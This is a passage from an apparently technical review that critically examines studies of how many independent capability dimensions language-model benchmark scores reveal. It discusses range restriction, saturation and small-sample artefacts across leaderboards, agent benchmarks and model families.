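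With seven models, the sampling error is still large. Five benchmarks would have these d_eff values if every pair correlated at 0.89 in the large-model period and at 0.72 in the competition period. For a single correlation over seven models, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.44 to 0.98 in the large-model period and from −0.07 to 0.96 in the competition period. Averaging over ten pairs gives a more precise estimate, but the gain is limited because all ten come from the same seven models. The rise in d_eff could be real, or it could come from which seven models happened to have complete scores.

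Krakauer treats it as real and argues that the general trend of improvement cannot explain it. Models released within six months of one another are barely affected by that trend, so the 77 per cent should reflect how much they actually have in common. The share for all 19 models also fell to 77 per cent, from 90 per cent, when Krakauer removed the time trend. Krakauer takes the match as a sign that the field as a whole has diverged as much as the models from that period.

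The argument is sound for the competition period but weaker for the large-model period, which lasted 13 months. At 34 points a year on MATH, the trend alone would produce a gap of about 37 points between the first and last models of the large-model period, compared with about 17 for the competition period. The shared trend therefore contributes more to the correlations in the large-model period. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own table of benchmark correlations, where the median correlation is 0.73. Benchmarks whose models span many years tend to correlate more strongly with one another, and results on a benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 can more easily diverge from the rest.

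Subtracting the time trend raises d_eff for the same 19 models and benchmarks from 1.23 to 1.61. The rise from the large-model period to the competition period, from 1.19 to 1.62, is only slightly larger. Krakauer's match could therefore also mean that the general factor accounted for about 77 per cent of the variance throughout, once the trend was removed, and that the large-model period looked more uniform because it was longer. Subtracting the trend within the large-model period alone, or dividing the whole record into windows of equal length, would help to decide between the two readings, but Krakauer reports neither analysis.

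The two cohorts may also differ in their range of ability. On a 0 to 100 scale of the general factor, the large-model period includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, the lowest-scoring of the 19 models, and GPT-4, at 58. The average benchmark score rises from 59 per cent in the large-model period to 80 per cent in the competition period, leaving less room between the average and the maximum. If ability varied less in the later cohort, range restriction would weaken its correlations and raise d_eff.

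### Adding models one at a time

Krakauer also avoids period boundaries by using an expanding window, adding models in order of release and repeating the analysis at each step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share stays above 90 per cent throughout. It peaks at 95.5 per cent when Claude 3 Opus is added in early 2024 and ends at 93.3 per cent. The second component's share grows from 3.1 to 3.9 per cent.

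These changes are far smaller than the fall to 64 per cent in the separate periods. The final window still contains the weak models of earlier years, and the gap between them and the newest models accounts for most of the variance. Krakauer therefore regards the separate periods as the better guide. But the expanding window draws on more data, with 22 models in its last estimate compared with four in the last separate period.

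For five benchmarks, Krakauer's text describes a rise in d_eff from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrive. The 1.9 can't be right, because the last window contains all 19 models, and the eigenvalues printed for them (4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03) give 1.23, the same value as in Krakauer's summary figure. When the first component holds 90 per cent of the variance, d_eff can be at most 1/0.9², or about 1.23; a d_eff of 1.9 would require a share of 73 per cent or less. The 1.9 is probably left over from an earlier, smaller data set, since one passage starts this window in mid-2024 and another starts it at Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model. The expanding window therefore does not support a rise to nearly two dimensions.

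Krakauer then tests whether the structure changed at a particular time. The test keeps a running total of each value's deviation from the series average and finds where that total is furthest from zero, since a sudden change of level makes the total drift. Krakauer compares the result with 10,000 random reorderings of the series and finds a change point in early 2024, both for the first component's share (p = 0.004) and for the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second (p < 0.001).

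These p-values are hard to interpret. Each window contains all the models in the previous window plus one, so neighbouring values are similar, and a smooth series drifts further than a reshuffled one even if nothing unusual has happened. Krakauer acknowledges that the windows overlap and that the test cannot distinguish a gradual trend from a structural break. The largest change in the ratio is also an increase, from about 12 to about 28 as models from GPT-4's time enter. The ratio peaks at 31 only with Llama 3.1, in the middle of the competition period, and then falls to 24. So the test is at least as likely to have detected the general factor strengthening as weakening.

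The general factor's meaning could change even if the share did not, because the loadings could shift. To check this, Krakauer measures the angle between the first components of successive windows. On four benchmarks, the angle never exceeds 0.57 degrees. On five, most steps are between one and three degrees, but the component rotates by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 enters. Krakauer calls this "The Great Rotation" and considers it the study's most consequential result.

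A leave-one-out analysis, which drops each model in turn, suggests that most of the rotation reflects the influence of one unusual model in a small cohort. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 models turns the component by 5.6 degrees, and dropping either GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1 turns it by more than three degrees. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length, but V3 is a conventional chat model, so the largest shift did not come from a reasoning model in the usual sense. The rotation of 6.4 degrees is small in any case. It corresponds to a cosine of 0.994, so the benchmarks have nearly the same weights before and after.

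### Do new training methods open new dimensions?

Krakauer proposes from these results that, generally, developers within a period follow similar recipes, abilities rise together, and the existing battery comes to measure a single axis. A new training method then creates differences that the old battery was not designed to measure, so "epoch transitions open new dimensions that require new benchmarks to detect." If this is right, d_eff could stay near one on any fixed battery while the ambient capability dimension, D, keeps growing.

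The timing only partly fits this account. The drop from 92 to 77 per cent happened before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer attributes that drop to mixture-of-experts designs, tool use, fine-tuning for code and reasoning chains, but does not test these causes against one another. Only the four models from the reasoning period provide evidence about the effect of reasoning training itself. Krakauer describes the second component for these models as separating "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA Diamond) from "breadth of recall" (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval). But GPQA Diamond is not in the four-benchmark battery, so the "depth of search" group contains only MATH.

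Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks and examines the correlations between the remainders. The ten correlations average −0.24, and seven are negative, which Krakauer interprets as a set of trade-offs between abilities. However, the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so removing the first component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average scaled score. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a high value on one benchmark has to go with low values on others. When k remainders have equal variance and add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/(k − 1), which for five benchmarks is −0.25, almost the observed value.

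The positive correlations are more informative. MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which Krakauer describes as a reasoning group and an execution group. The same pairs stand out when Krakauer removes the time trend instead of the general factor. But MATH and GPQA Diamond are also the hard tests of the five, while GSM8K and HumanEval are among the easier ones. Models make their fastest gains on easy tests before hard ones, so a single underlying ability could produce both groups. Krakauer finds that the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the large-model period to 0.13 in the competition period, and takes this as a sign of specialisation. With cohorts of seven, the drop is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence when the pair is one of ten.

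Krakauer also suggests that general ability now depends less on procedural work because models have begun to outsource that work to tools such as code interpreters. The evidence is that HumanEval's loading on the first component is 0.45 in the five-benchmark battery but only 0.20 when MMLU-Pro is added as a sixth. Only nine models have all six scores, so the two figures differ in both battery and cohort. As Krakauer points out, these benchmarks were meant for models working without tools, which makes them poor evidence of how tools affect ability.

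A larger data set suggests a different source of new axes. Burnham's "Claudiness" component, from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, has borderline significance and seems to reflect one developer's priorities. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini are at the same end of it as several versions of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

Krakauer acknowledges most of these limits, calling the statistical conclusions provisional because the sample is small, and the second dimension "suggestive" but not something the data can confirm. The discussion section makes a stronger claim, that the dimensions of capability are "expanding and diversifying".

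### Evidence from 2026

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a check on newer models. It uses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. A single operator runs every test on the leaderboard under the same conditions, which removes one weakness of scores collected from model cards. The complete part of the table has 96 rows and 12 benchmarks. Each row is one model at one setting of reasoning effort, so a model can appear more than once. The benchmarks include agentic tasks and simulated professional work, where one would expect to see a new capability dimension if new training methods had created one.

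Zhu nevertheless finds one dominant factor. The first component holds 79.4 per cent of the variance, and the second eigenvalue is 0.91, below the parallel-analysis threshold of 1.57. These figures imply a d_eff of about 1.56, higher than Krakauer's 1.23 for all 19 models. Part of the difference comes from the number of benchmarks, since five benchmarks with the same average squared correlation as Zhu's twelve would have a d_eff of about 1.46. The remaining gap could mean that models have diverged, or only that Zhu's benchmarks are more varied and less saturated. Zhu's table is a single snapshot with no division into periods, so it cannot separate these explanations.

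The scores show signs of some finer structure. After removing the effect of release date, Zhu extracted three factors that correspond roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics problems. But no rule for choosing the number of factors supports three, and two of the three pairs of factors correlate at about 0.7. Zhu also tried to predict each economic benchmark (the agentic and professional tasks) from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance, and a three-factor description explained 81 per cent. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods that use decision trees.

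In Zhu's three-factor solution, removing the effect of release date lowers the first factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, close to Krakauer's 13-point drop on a related measure. But the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so Zhu's 96 rows are too few to establish whether a change of about 15 points is real. Krakauer's cohorts of seven are even less likely to be enough.

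Coding and science scores have also remained correlated since reasoning models appeared. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares SWE-bench Verified with GPQA Diamond for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026 and finds a correlation of 0.72. Part of that correlation comes from general improvement over the 21 months, and it may be weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

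## Leaderboards sorted by ability or submission date

The largest of Krakauer's periods contained eight models. Public leaderboards contain hundreds or thousands, enough to estimate d_eff with little sampling error. Researchers have mostly sorted these models by score and compared weak with strong, using score as a proxy for generation. Later models tend to score higher, but so do larger ones, and a small new model can rank below a large old one. A difference in d_eff between the bottom and the top of a leaderboard could therefore reflect size or training budget instead of time. The main exception is SWE-bench, where agents have submission dates and can be sorted by them.

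### From the weakest models to the strongest

Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard by overall score and computed d_eff in a 500-model window that they moved up the ranking 200 places at a time. They used the leaderboard's six benchmarks: MATH, GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (following explicit instructions) and BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks). d_eff was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest.

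The Mann–Kendall test for a decline compares every pair of windows and counts how often d_eff is lower in the later one. It gave τ = −0.42 (p = 0.007), which means that d_eff fell in 71 per cent of the pairs. The p-value is too small, because neighbouring windows share 300 of their 500 models. The test is also designed to detect a steady trend, so it is poorly suited to a curve that falls and then rises.

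Sha and Zhao conclude from the fall in d_eff that the scores of stronger models are more positively correlated. Scores bunching together as models improve could also lower d_eff, because it uses unscaled scores and so gives less weight to benchmarks on which the models differ less. But when they rescaled every benchmark to the same variance within each window, the decline became steeper (τ = −0.72), so shrinking variance did not cause it.

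However, the control doesn't rule out noise as an explanation. Very weak models probably score close to guessing level on the hardest multiple-choice tests, so their scores differ largely by luck. Luck on one benchmark is unrelated to luck on another, which would make d_eff high at the bottom of the ranking even if the models there had no distinctive strengths. Rescaling can't remove this noise, and it gives a benchmark full of noise the same weight as the others, which may be why the decline became steeper.

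The recovery among the strongest models is better supported. Sha and Zhao drew 300 models from the upper-middle plateau and 300 from the strongest group, computed d_eff for each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average d_eff was 1.60 for the plateau and 2.68 for the strongest group, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.81 to 1.35. Because the samples are the same size, the cohort-size artefact cannot explain the gap. They also report a Cohen's d of 7.8, which is the difference of 1.08 divided by its standard error of 0.14. It therefore measures the precision of the estimate and, unlike an ordinary effect size, indicates little about how large the difference is.

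Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models come from developers with different priorities, such as reasoning, instruction-following or knowledge, while upper-middle models are incremental improvements on one another. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The top half against the whole

Wang compared each full leaderboard with the half of its models that had the highest average scores. The six-benchmark data here are a subset of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the twelve-benchmark data add six older tests.

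| Battery | Models, whole and top half | d_eff, whole | d_eff, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 benchmarks | 458 and 229 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| 12 benchmarks | 295 and 148 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| 31 benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 49 and 25 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

The first two increases are far too large to be sampling error. With six benchmarks, the 95 per cent intervals are 1.77 to 2.02 for the whole cohort and 2.60 to 3.11 for the top half. If the top half were treated as a later generation, the difference would look like rapid growth in capability dimensions.

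But range restriction produces the same pattern. In a cohort of mixed ability, strong models beat weak ones on nearly every benchmark, which makes the benchmarks correlate. Among models of similar overall ability, each model's particular strengths and weaknesses account for more of the differences in scores, so the correlations weaken and d_eff rises.

Suppose six benchmarks each have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.8. Then 0.8 of each benchmark's variance comes from the general factor, 0.2 is specific to the benchmark, and d_eff is 1.43. If we remove enough of the weakest and strongest models to halve the general factor's variance to 0.4, while the specific part stays at 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. d_eff then rises to 1.86, although no model has gained an ability. Halving the general factor's variance again raises d_eff to 2.67, and a third halving raises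 it to 3.86. Because the steps get larger each time, a series of increasingly similar cohorts could look like accelerating growth.

Wang's results for all 4,576 models allow a more direct comparison. The whole leaderboard has a d_eff of 1.78, equivalent to a uniform correlation of 0.69. If ability follows a normal distribution, the top half of models has 36 per cent of the full leaderboard's variance in average score, and the top tenth has 17 per cent. The last column below shows how this reduction in variance alone would affect d_eff.

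| Models kept | d_eff reported by Wang | d_eff from range restriction alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| Top 80% | 2.19 | 2.4 |
| Top half | 2.45 | 3.3 |
| Top fifth | 3.17 | 4.5 |
| Top tenth | 3.94 | 5.1 |

Range restriction alone would have raised d_eff by more than the observed rise. The calculation is idealised, and its numbers are too high partly because it assumes that all benchmarks correlate equally. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96 in Sha and Zhao's analysis, so they remain near-duplicates even when the range of ability is much narrower. Still, Wang's series can be explained without assuming that the strongest models have dimensions the others lack. For the twelve benchmarks, the same calculation predicts 4.5 for the top half, and the observed value is 4.80, with an interval from 4.15 to 5.20.

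Range restriction can also increase a factor count. In Wang's twelve-benchmark data, one component is above the noise in the whole cohort and two are in the top half. In the idealised calculation, selecting the top half reduces the total variance from 12 to 6.8. Computing correlations scales it back up to 12, which multiplies every component except the first by 1.77. A second component with an eigenvalue of 1.0 would become 1.77, above the noise limit of about 1.65 for 148 models, and would count as a real factor even though the models' specific strengths had not changed.

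Removing the effect of model size from the scores also raises d_eff. Zhu cites Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard. When Kearns subtracted the score that a scaling law predicted for each model, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If six benchmarks all correlated at these values, d_eff would rise from 1.97 to 2.79. When Wang removed the effect of parameter count from the twelve-benchmark top half, d_eff rose only from 4.80 to 5.11, perhaps because selecting by score had already removed much of the variation in size.

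Kearns also warns of survivorship bias, because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. A cohort of released frontier models would then have a restricted range even before it is split. If the leading companies' models became more similar in overall ability over time, that alone would raise d_eff from one release period to the next.

The Epoch AI result instead falls from 7.12 to 5.71, even though range restriction should have raised it. By the approximate finite-sample formula, going from 49 models to 25 would lower an estimate of 7.12 to about 6.2, which is almost two thirds of the drop. Wang also filled gaps in this table with averages, which inflates d_eff, so the top 25 models would have a lower value if they had fewer gaps than the rest. This is the broadest of Wang's batteries and in principle the most interesting, but these figures are poor evidence for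 a trend in either direction.

### Do the two analyses conflict?

Sha and Zhao emphasise that d_eff declines as models get stronger, while Wang emphasises that it rises on the frontier. Both used the same 4,576 models, so they can hardly both be describing a general effect of ability, but they compared different subsets. Wang's slices all include the best models and differ in how far down the ranking they extend. Sha and Zhao's windows each contain 500 models and move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

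In both studies, d_eff is higher for the strongest models than for all models together. Wang's d_eff is 3.94 for the top tenth of models and 1.78 for all models. Sha and Zhao's is 2.52 for the top window and 1.66 for all models. Their values are probably lower because they did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance. Sha and Zhao also computed d_eff for the weakest models, which Wang did not. It was 2.65, also well above the value for all models, so a high d_eff is not unique to strong models.

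A window in the upper middle is just as narrow in rank, but its d_eff is only 1.40, which is harder to explain. A value that low requires one component to hold about 84 per cent of the variance. This component is unlikely to be the general factor, because 500 neighbouring models in a crowded part of the ranking have almost the same average score. Among models with the same average, one that does better on some benchmarks must do worse on others. The covariances between benchmarks must then be negative on average, and the dominant component must be mostly a trade-off between benchmarks.

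IFEval is a likely candidate for one side of this trade-off. It has the weakest correlations with the other five benchmarks, and removing it changes the d_eff of the whole leaderboard by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark. Models tuned to follow instructions may do much better on IFEval than other models with the same average score. If so, that would undercut Sha and Zhao's conclusion that stronger models' scores become more positively correlated. d_eff could not have established that conclusion in any case, because it ignores the sign of a correlation.

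The sign of the correlation can change with the choice of models. MATH and MuSR correlate at about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard, but at −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models. Sha and Zhao found that model size explains part of the difference, since the correlation falls to 0.32 when they control for size in the 3,502 models whose size they could determine. Within the group of 188, however, controlling for size leaves the correlation almost unchanged at −0.63, so the selection of models or their training must also matter.

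An older study, *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), found stronger positive correlations between basic abilities in larger models, which it described as a "Matthew effect". But it compared only eight models, with two or three in each size group (small, medium and large), so it adds little to the evidence from the leaderboard.

Range restriction does not obviously explain the gap between 1.60 and 2.68, because in the idealised case of equally correlated benchmarks, a window of 500 models would have a d_eff of about 5 in either place. The strongest models on this leaderboard probably have more varied profiles than those just below them, but we cannot tell from a single ranking whether the strongest models of one year have more varied profiles than the strongest of the year before.

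### Coding agents in order of submission

SWE-bench Verified allows a real comparison over time. Sha and Zhao ordered its 134 agents by submission date and found that d_eff fell by 28 per cent as the average share of tasks solved rose from 25 to 66 per cent (τ = −0.56, p = 0.02). They also compared early agents with late ones and found that d_eff fell by 17 per cent while the solve rate rose from 40 to 64 per cent. The average correlation between two agents' task results was higher in the late group, at 0.55 compared with 0.43 in the early group.

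Saturation alone can cause such a fall. A pass/fail task that a share p of agents solve has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them solve it, but only 0.048 at 95 per cent and 0.010 at 99 per cent. Since Sha and Zhao do not rescale the tasks, one that nearly every agent solves adds little to d_eff. Ten unrelated tasks, each solved by half the agents, give a d_eff of 10. If five of them become easy enough for 95 per cent of agents to solve, d_eff drops to 6.8, and at 99 per cent it drops to 5.4, even though the tasks are still unrelated.

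Rescaling would prevent this fall, but it would also magnify the noise in the few remaining failures, which raises d_eff. Saturation can therefore lower d_eff when researchers use raw scores and raise it when they use correlations, so two studies of the same models could report opposite trends.

To separate saturation from a real change, Sha and Zhao selected the 70 of 500 tasks whose variance changed by less than 20 per cent between early and late agents. On these tasks the decline disappeared, and d_eff varied between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend (τ = 0.05, p = 1.0). They call the original decline partly an artefact and advise caution with task-level trends when pass rates are high.

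This control is limited because the 70 tasks are not typical. A task's variance stays the same if its pass rate hardly moves or if it crosses the midpoint symmetrically, for example from 30 to 70 per cent. When the average solve rate more than doubles, tasks with a steady pass rate have mostly not benefited from general progress, so they should depend less on the general factor. Their d_eff is indeed about twice the full benchmark's 7.9. The difference between 13.6 and 18.2 is also a quarter of the larger value, nearly as big as the decline being tested, so the fluctuations could hide a modest real fall.

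Sha and Zhao also added one randomly chosen early agent to the late cohort and found that d_eff increased in 86 per cent of trials. They take this as a sign that the late agents have become more alike. But adding almost any agent tends to raise d_eff, because larger cohorts have higher values. The test would be more convincing if they had compared these results with those from adding another late agent.

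The components themselves show change between generations more clearly. The second component of SWE-bench Verified separates agents submitted before 2025 from later ones. It correctly orders a random pair, one from each group, 97 per cent of the time. Sha and Zhao attribute this separation to a change in how agents navigate a code repository. If they are right, a new generation can add an axis to the pooled data while its own members become more alike. An estimate within each cohort would miss that axis, because the axis mostly describes the difference between cohorts.

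On BigCodeBench, d_eff fell at every step, from 4.9 to 2.7, as Sha and Zhao moved from weaker to stronger models. The series is ordered by ability rather than time and has no control like the one for SWE-bench, so saturation could explain the decline. The values are also hard to reconcile with the d_eff of 28.9 for all 153 models. On the paper's saturation curve, about six randomly chosen models would give a d_eff of 4.9, so either the groups were very small or the calculation differed from the main one.

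Saturation is likely to affect most comparisons that span several years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that saturation is widespread and increases with a benchmark's age. Krakauer calls this a "moving battery", because the set of benchmarks that still separate the best models keeps changing. Keeping the saturated benchmarks distorts the estimates, but replacing them means the battery is no longer fixed.

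Wang's twelve-benchmark data provide another comparison over time. Wang divided the models into four quarters by date and, for each quarter, chose the seven benchmarks that together captured the most variance in all twelve. The seven captured 96.6 per cent in the first quarter and 95.8 per cent in the last, and sets chosen in one quarter captured at least 92.8 per cent in any other. The correlations therefore seem to have changed little. However, seven benchmarks out of twelve will capture most of the variance over a wide range of d_eff, so this measure is not very sensitive to changes in d_eff. The dates may also be unreliable, because another early-against-late split in the same appendix uses alphabetical order as a rough substitute for release date.

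*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) divides 53 models at October 2024 and recomputes its main results for each half. This tests whether each result still meets a fixed criterion in both halves, but does not measure a change in d_eff. One of the results is that two benchmarks are more likely to rank models similarly if a language model marks the answers to both than if both are meant to test the same concept. This matters for any long series, because if a leaderboard moved from exact answer keys to marking by language models, its benchmarks could become more correlated, and d_eff could fall, without any change in what the models can do.

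## Model families of increasing size

Developers often train several models with the same recipe and release them at different sizes. Meta's Llama 2, for example, comes with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Comparing models within such a family is cleaner than comparing models by release date, because the training method hardly changes. But the comparison shows the effect of size rather than of a new generation, and it leaves out new training methods, which Krakauer expects to open new dimensions.

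### Growth along fixed axes

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. Their benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance and the first three about 97 per cent, which implies a d_eff of about 1.5. They interpret the three components as general ability, reasoning and programming.

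They then related each model's position on a component, S, to its training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

S = ν + θ log C

Here ν is the family's starting point and θ is the rate at which it turns compute into ability. Each family has its own ν and θ for each component. Within families, the line fits the first component with an R² above 0.9, and the second and third components generally follow the same pattern.

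Multiplying the compute by ten moves a model a set distance through the same three-dimensional space, without adding dimensions. The law describes the level of ability, which grows logarithmically with compute, and does not establish whether dimensionality also grows logarithmically. A family that followed the equation exactly would have a d_eff of 1 at any size, because all its scores would be straight-line functions of log compute and therefore perfectly correlated. The second and third components exist because families differ from one another. StarCoder, for instance, learned mainly from code.

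Differences between families can still grow with compute. The gap between families f and g on a component is

(ν_f − ν_g) + (θ_f − θ_g) log C,

so if one family gains faster than the other, the gap changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase. Large models could then have a higher d_eff than small ones without any new axis. Ruan and colleagues extracted their components once, from all 77 models together, so their analysis can't show whether a fourth axis appears among the largest.

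### A reported collapse

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared dimensionality at different stages of scaling and concluded that it falls. The data are scores for 63 base models from 16 families on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions), ARC (school science), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and MMLU.

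The grouping depends on a slope, which is the change in a family's TruthfulQA score divided by the change in its HellaSwag score from one model size to the next. In small models the slope is often negative because HellaSwag scores rise with size while TruthfulQA scores fall. Amin calls this the tax phase. In larger models both scores rise, which is the bonus phase. The size at which the slope changes sign ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon.

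| Group | Models | Families | d_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (slope below −0.1) | 26 | 8 | 1.38 |
| Bonus (slope above 0.1) | 27 | 14 | 1.22 |
| Frontier | 3 | 3 | 1.15 |

The other seven models have slopes close to zero, and Amin left them out of the comparison.

The last value is very weak evidence because it comes from only three models. Even if the models' scores on the five benchmarks were unrelated and normally distributed with the same spread, d_eff would be 1.15 or lower about 7 per cent of the time. Without this group, the collapse consists of a single drop from 1.38 to 1.22.

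The groups are also not ordered by size. A Phi model with 1 billion parameters belongs with the cooperative models because its developers used carefully selected training data, while a larger Pythia model can still be in the tax phase. The analysis is also partly circular, because it groups models by how two benchmark scores move together and then includes those two among the five benchmarks in d_eff, which measures how scores move together.

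It isn't clear that the change of sign should lower d_eff, because d_eff doesn't depend on the sign of a correlation. Across the eight Pythia models, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.989, which gives the pair a d_eff of 1.01. In the bonus group they correlate at 0.71, or 0.82 after Amin subtracts each family's average, for a d_eff of 1.33 or 1.20. By this comparison, the pair is closer to a single axis when one score falls as the other rises. An appendix nevertheless describes reasoning and truthfulness as varying independently below the turning point, with a d_eff of about 2, which would require a correlation near zero.

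A wider range of ability in the second group, the reverse of range restriction, could explain the fall from 1.38 to 1.22. If each of the five benchmarks reflects general ability to the same degree, plus a specific part that stays constant, the spread of general ability needs to be only 31 per cent wider in the second group to produce the whole fall. Small models probably score close to guessing on MMLU, so a group that includes larger models could easily have a wider spread.

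The Pythia family offers a test that doesn't mix training recipes, but its results are hard to use. Amin reports that the second eigenvalue falls from 1.06 at 410 million parameters to 0.40 at 12 billion, following a power law with an exponent of −0.72, but that exponent would give 0.09 at 12 billion. Correlations can't be computed from a single model, so each value must also come from several sizes together. If Amin added the models in order of size, the first value rests on three models. The turning point is uncertain too. The estimate for Pythia is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion.

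The choice of benchmarks also limits the claim. All five belonged to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the operators replaced because models had begun to saturate it. None of these benchmarks tests programming, instruction-following or agentic work, so even a well-established collapse on them would leave open whether models had come to differ in newer abilities.

Amin compares successive product generations at similar sizes, using measurements of the models' internal states. The similarity between a model's internal states on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts was 0.025 in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 in Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. The dimensionality of a model's internal states was 22.4 for Gemma 3 and 25.8 for Gemma 4, both with 4 billion parameters, an increase of 15 per cent. However, the two Gemma models have different architectures. This dimensionality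 also describes a single model, whereas d_eff describes the differences between models, and a model can use more internal directions without differing from other models in more ways.

### Old axes and new ones at the frontier

Amin's companion paper, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, studies commercial models rather than base models. It proposes a cascade in which old benchmark axes lock together while new ones appear, but its measurements cover much less than the whole cascade.

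The main measurement is the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores, which is 0.72 across 34 models and gives a d_eff of 1.32 for the two benchmarks. In a core set of 23 models, which excludes duplicate settings and older or less certain entries, the correlation drops to 0.65 and d_eff rises to 1.41. Within each company that has at least four models, the correlation is above 0.87, so much of the remaining variation is between companies.

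Part of that variation may come from test settings. Amin fits a line that predicts the science score from the coding score and finds a typical error of 8.2 points. GPT-5.4 moves 7.8 points relative to that line when it runs with more computation per answer. A model's distance from the line therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting strength or weakness.

Nine models also have scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The three benchmarks have eigenvalues of 2.46, 0.42 and 0.11, which give a d_eff of 1.43, not the frontier value of 1.75 that *Lying Is Just a Phase* cites as confirmation that a third axis is active. The HLE scores are also poor evidence for a new axis because they correlate with GPQA Diamond at 0.886, more strongly than the coding scores do. The top five coding models span 26.4 points on HLE, but mostly along an axis that GPQA Diamond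 already measures.

Amin also measured a second transition inside the models, at 30 to 72 billion parameters. In the OPT family, internal coupling rises to 0.876 at 13 billion parameters, drops to 0.356 at 30 billion and recovers slightly to 0.396 at 66 billion. Large models from four other families have values around 0.2. The coupling therefore does not simply strengthen with size, which fits badly with a steady collapse, but these values do not measure the number of dimensions.

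The later stages are mostly forecasts. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* places a third transition at about 114 billion parameters, based on four models, evidence that Amin calls preliminary, and predicts a fourth at 200 to 400 billion. One of its seven predictions, all with dates and pass marks, is that the best coding scores will be within 2 points of each other by December 2026 while science scores stay more than 5 points apart. That result would confirm saturation, which can happen without any new ability.

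Another prediction is that IFEval, the instruction-following test, will become a new axis by December 2026. The prediction passes if IFEval's correlation with GPQA Diamond is above 0.6 and fails if it is below 0.3. These criteria are backwards, because a lower correlation favours a separate dimension. The d_eff of two benchmarks is 1.47 if they correlate at 0.6 and 1.83 if they correlate at 0.3.

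### Removing size from the scores

Subtracting the effect of model size weakens the correlations between scores but does not necessarily reveal more dimensions. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns counted factors before and after this subtraction, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 BBH subtasks. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score from the logarithm of the parameter count, with the guessing rate as its floor, and kept the residuals.

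| | Raw scores | Size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| First eigenvalue | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Factor count (parallel analysis) | 5 | 6 |
| d_eff if all pairs correlated equally | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Removing size lowers the first eigenvalue by a fifth and probably raises d_eff considerably. But the number of factors rises only from five to six, and the sixth is so close to the threshold that Kearns used five in all later models. Removing size therefore mainly weakens the general factor and adds at most one weak dimension.

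A sizeable general factor remains, explaining between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in subtask scores. It probably remains because parameter count is an imperfect measure of what makes a model good. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, and those differences can also raise or lower every score together.

Kearns makes a stronger argument from four factor models fitted to the same data. In the ordinary version, one factor accounts for 72 per cent of the variance that the subtasks share. In the preferred version, which includes the size of the AI models and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary version was an artifact of size.

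The other versions do not support that explanation. With the S-shaped relation but without size, the shares are already 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale therefore splits the dominant factor, and including size hardly affects the split. Kearns also fixed the number of factors at five in advance for all four versions, so they can't show whether more dimensions appear.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) separately estimated how strongly size affects each ability, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard. In their preferred statistical model, every answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, making seven factors for six benchmarks. They then related each factor to size, controlling for the type of training and who had submitted the model.

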